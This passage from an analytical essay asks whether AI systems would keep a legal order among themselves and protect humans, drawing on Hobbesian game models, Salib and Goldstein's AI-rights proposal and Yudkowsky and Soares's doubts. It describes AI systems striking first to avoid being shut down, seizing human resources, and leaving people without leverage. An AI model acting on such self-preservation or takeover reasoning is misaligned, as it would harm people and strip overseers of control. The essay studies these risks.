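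If software operates the circuit breakers and flies the drones, there may be no official left to refuse an unlawful order. Designers could train AI systems to refuse such orders, and the systems might do so more reliably than frightened officials. But if 1,000 systems are copies of one model, their refusals could amount to a single decision, which an attacker would have to corrupt only once.

The rules for punishing a breach can also backfire. *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers* (Li, 2022) models a king whose council must approve any persecution. If approval takes less than a unanimous vote, the king can seize the property of at least one member, which makes the throne valuable. Under some conditions, every council member then fights for it in every period. AI systems that could revoke one another's mandates by majority vote might have a similar reason to fight for control of the vote.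 Requiring unanimity would remove that incentive, but it would also let a guilty system veto its own punishment.

Most of these arguments assume that no party expects to win an open fight without serious losses. The balance of power between human states usually shifts over years, but a single training run could shift it between AI systems. A rule that was every system's best choice might no longer be the strongest system's best choice a few months later.

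### Whether people would still count

A group of AI systems might solve all of these problems and keep a stable legal order among themselves, but people would also want to know whether that order protected them.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that law could bring humans and AI systems into one legal order. They start from something close to Hobbes's state of nature, in which people might shut down a capable AI system whose goals differ from theirs, and the system, knowing this, has a reason to attack first. They propose giving such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. The two sides could then gain from many small trades, and each would have something to lose by attacking.

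They think people could have something to sell even to systems that are better at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Say an AI system can do either 100 designs or 50 repairs in an hour, and a person can do either 1 design or 5 repairs. The AI system could make 2 designs in the time it takes to do one repair. If it gives the person 1 design for each repair instead, it gains 5 designs for every hour the person works, and the person gets 5 designs instead of 1.

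This shows that trading with people can be better than ignoring them, but not that it is better than taking what they have. The AI system gains more by seizing the land and energy that support the person if it could use them to make 20 more designs an hour. The trade argument therefore holds only if somebody deters seizure, and if people can't do that themselves, other AI systems would have to.

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI systems would respect human property. They first question whether there would be several comparable systems at all, since one might surpass the rest, or several might build a joint successor. But even if a society of AI systems did form, they argue, its members could respect one another's property and not ours. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from his hen doesn't conclude that the farmer is a thief, and an AI system could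 likewise take human property without making other AI systems trust it less.

They add that AI systems may be able to inspect each other's minds, or redesign themselves so that others can verify they are trustworthy, and that people couldn't take part in deals that rely on these abilities. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. It's fairly safe to predict that the humans there would end up in charge, even though nobody can predict how.

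Weingast's game makes their argument more precise. People are group A, and another AI system is group B. B will defend A against a third system only if it expects to need A's help later. If it expects never to need that help, it gains 2 by standing aside and loses nothing afterwards, so it will stand aside whatever the value of *δ*.

An AI system that fears it will one day fall behind might want a rule that protects weaker parties in general, since a rule that protects only the strong could exclude it later. But it could also support a rule that protects all AI systems and nobody else, which is about as clear as one that includes people and leaves more for the systems to share.

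For now, people control the hardware, so Salib and Goldstein's bargain is at least possible. If the systems learned to build and run it without us, our position would be closer to that of the hen and the mice. Hens have no leverage over the farmer, but some people keep them as pets and look after them well because they like hens. Once the systems needed nothing from us, our place in the legal order would likewise depend on whether they cared about us.
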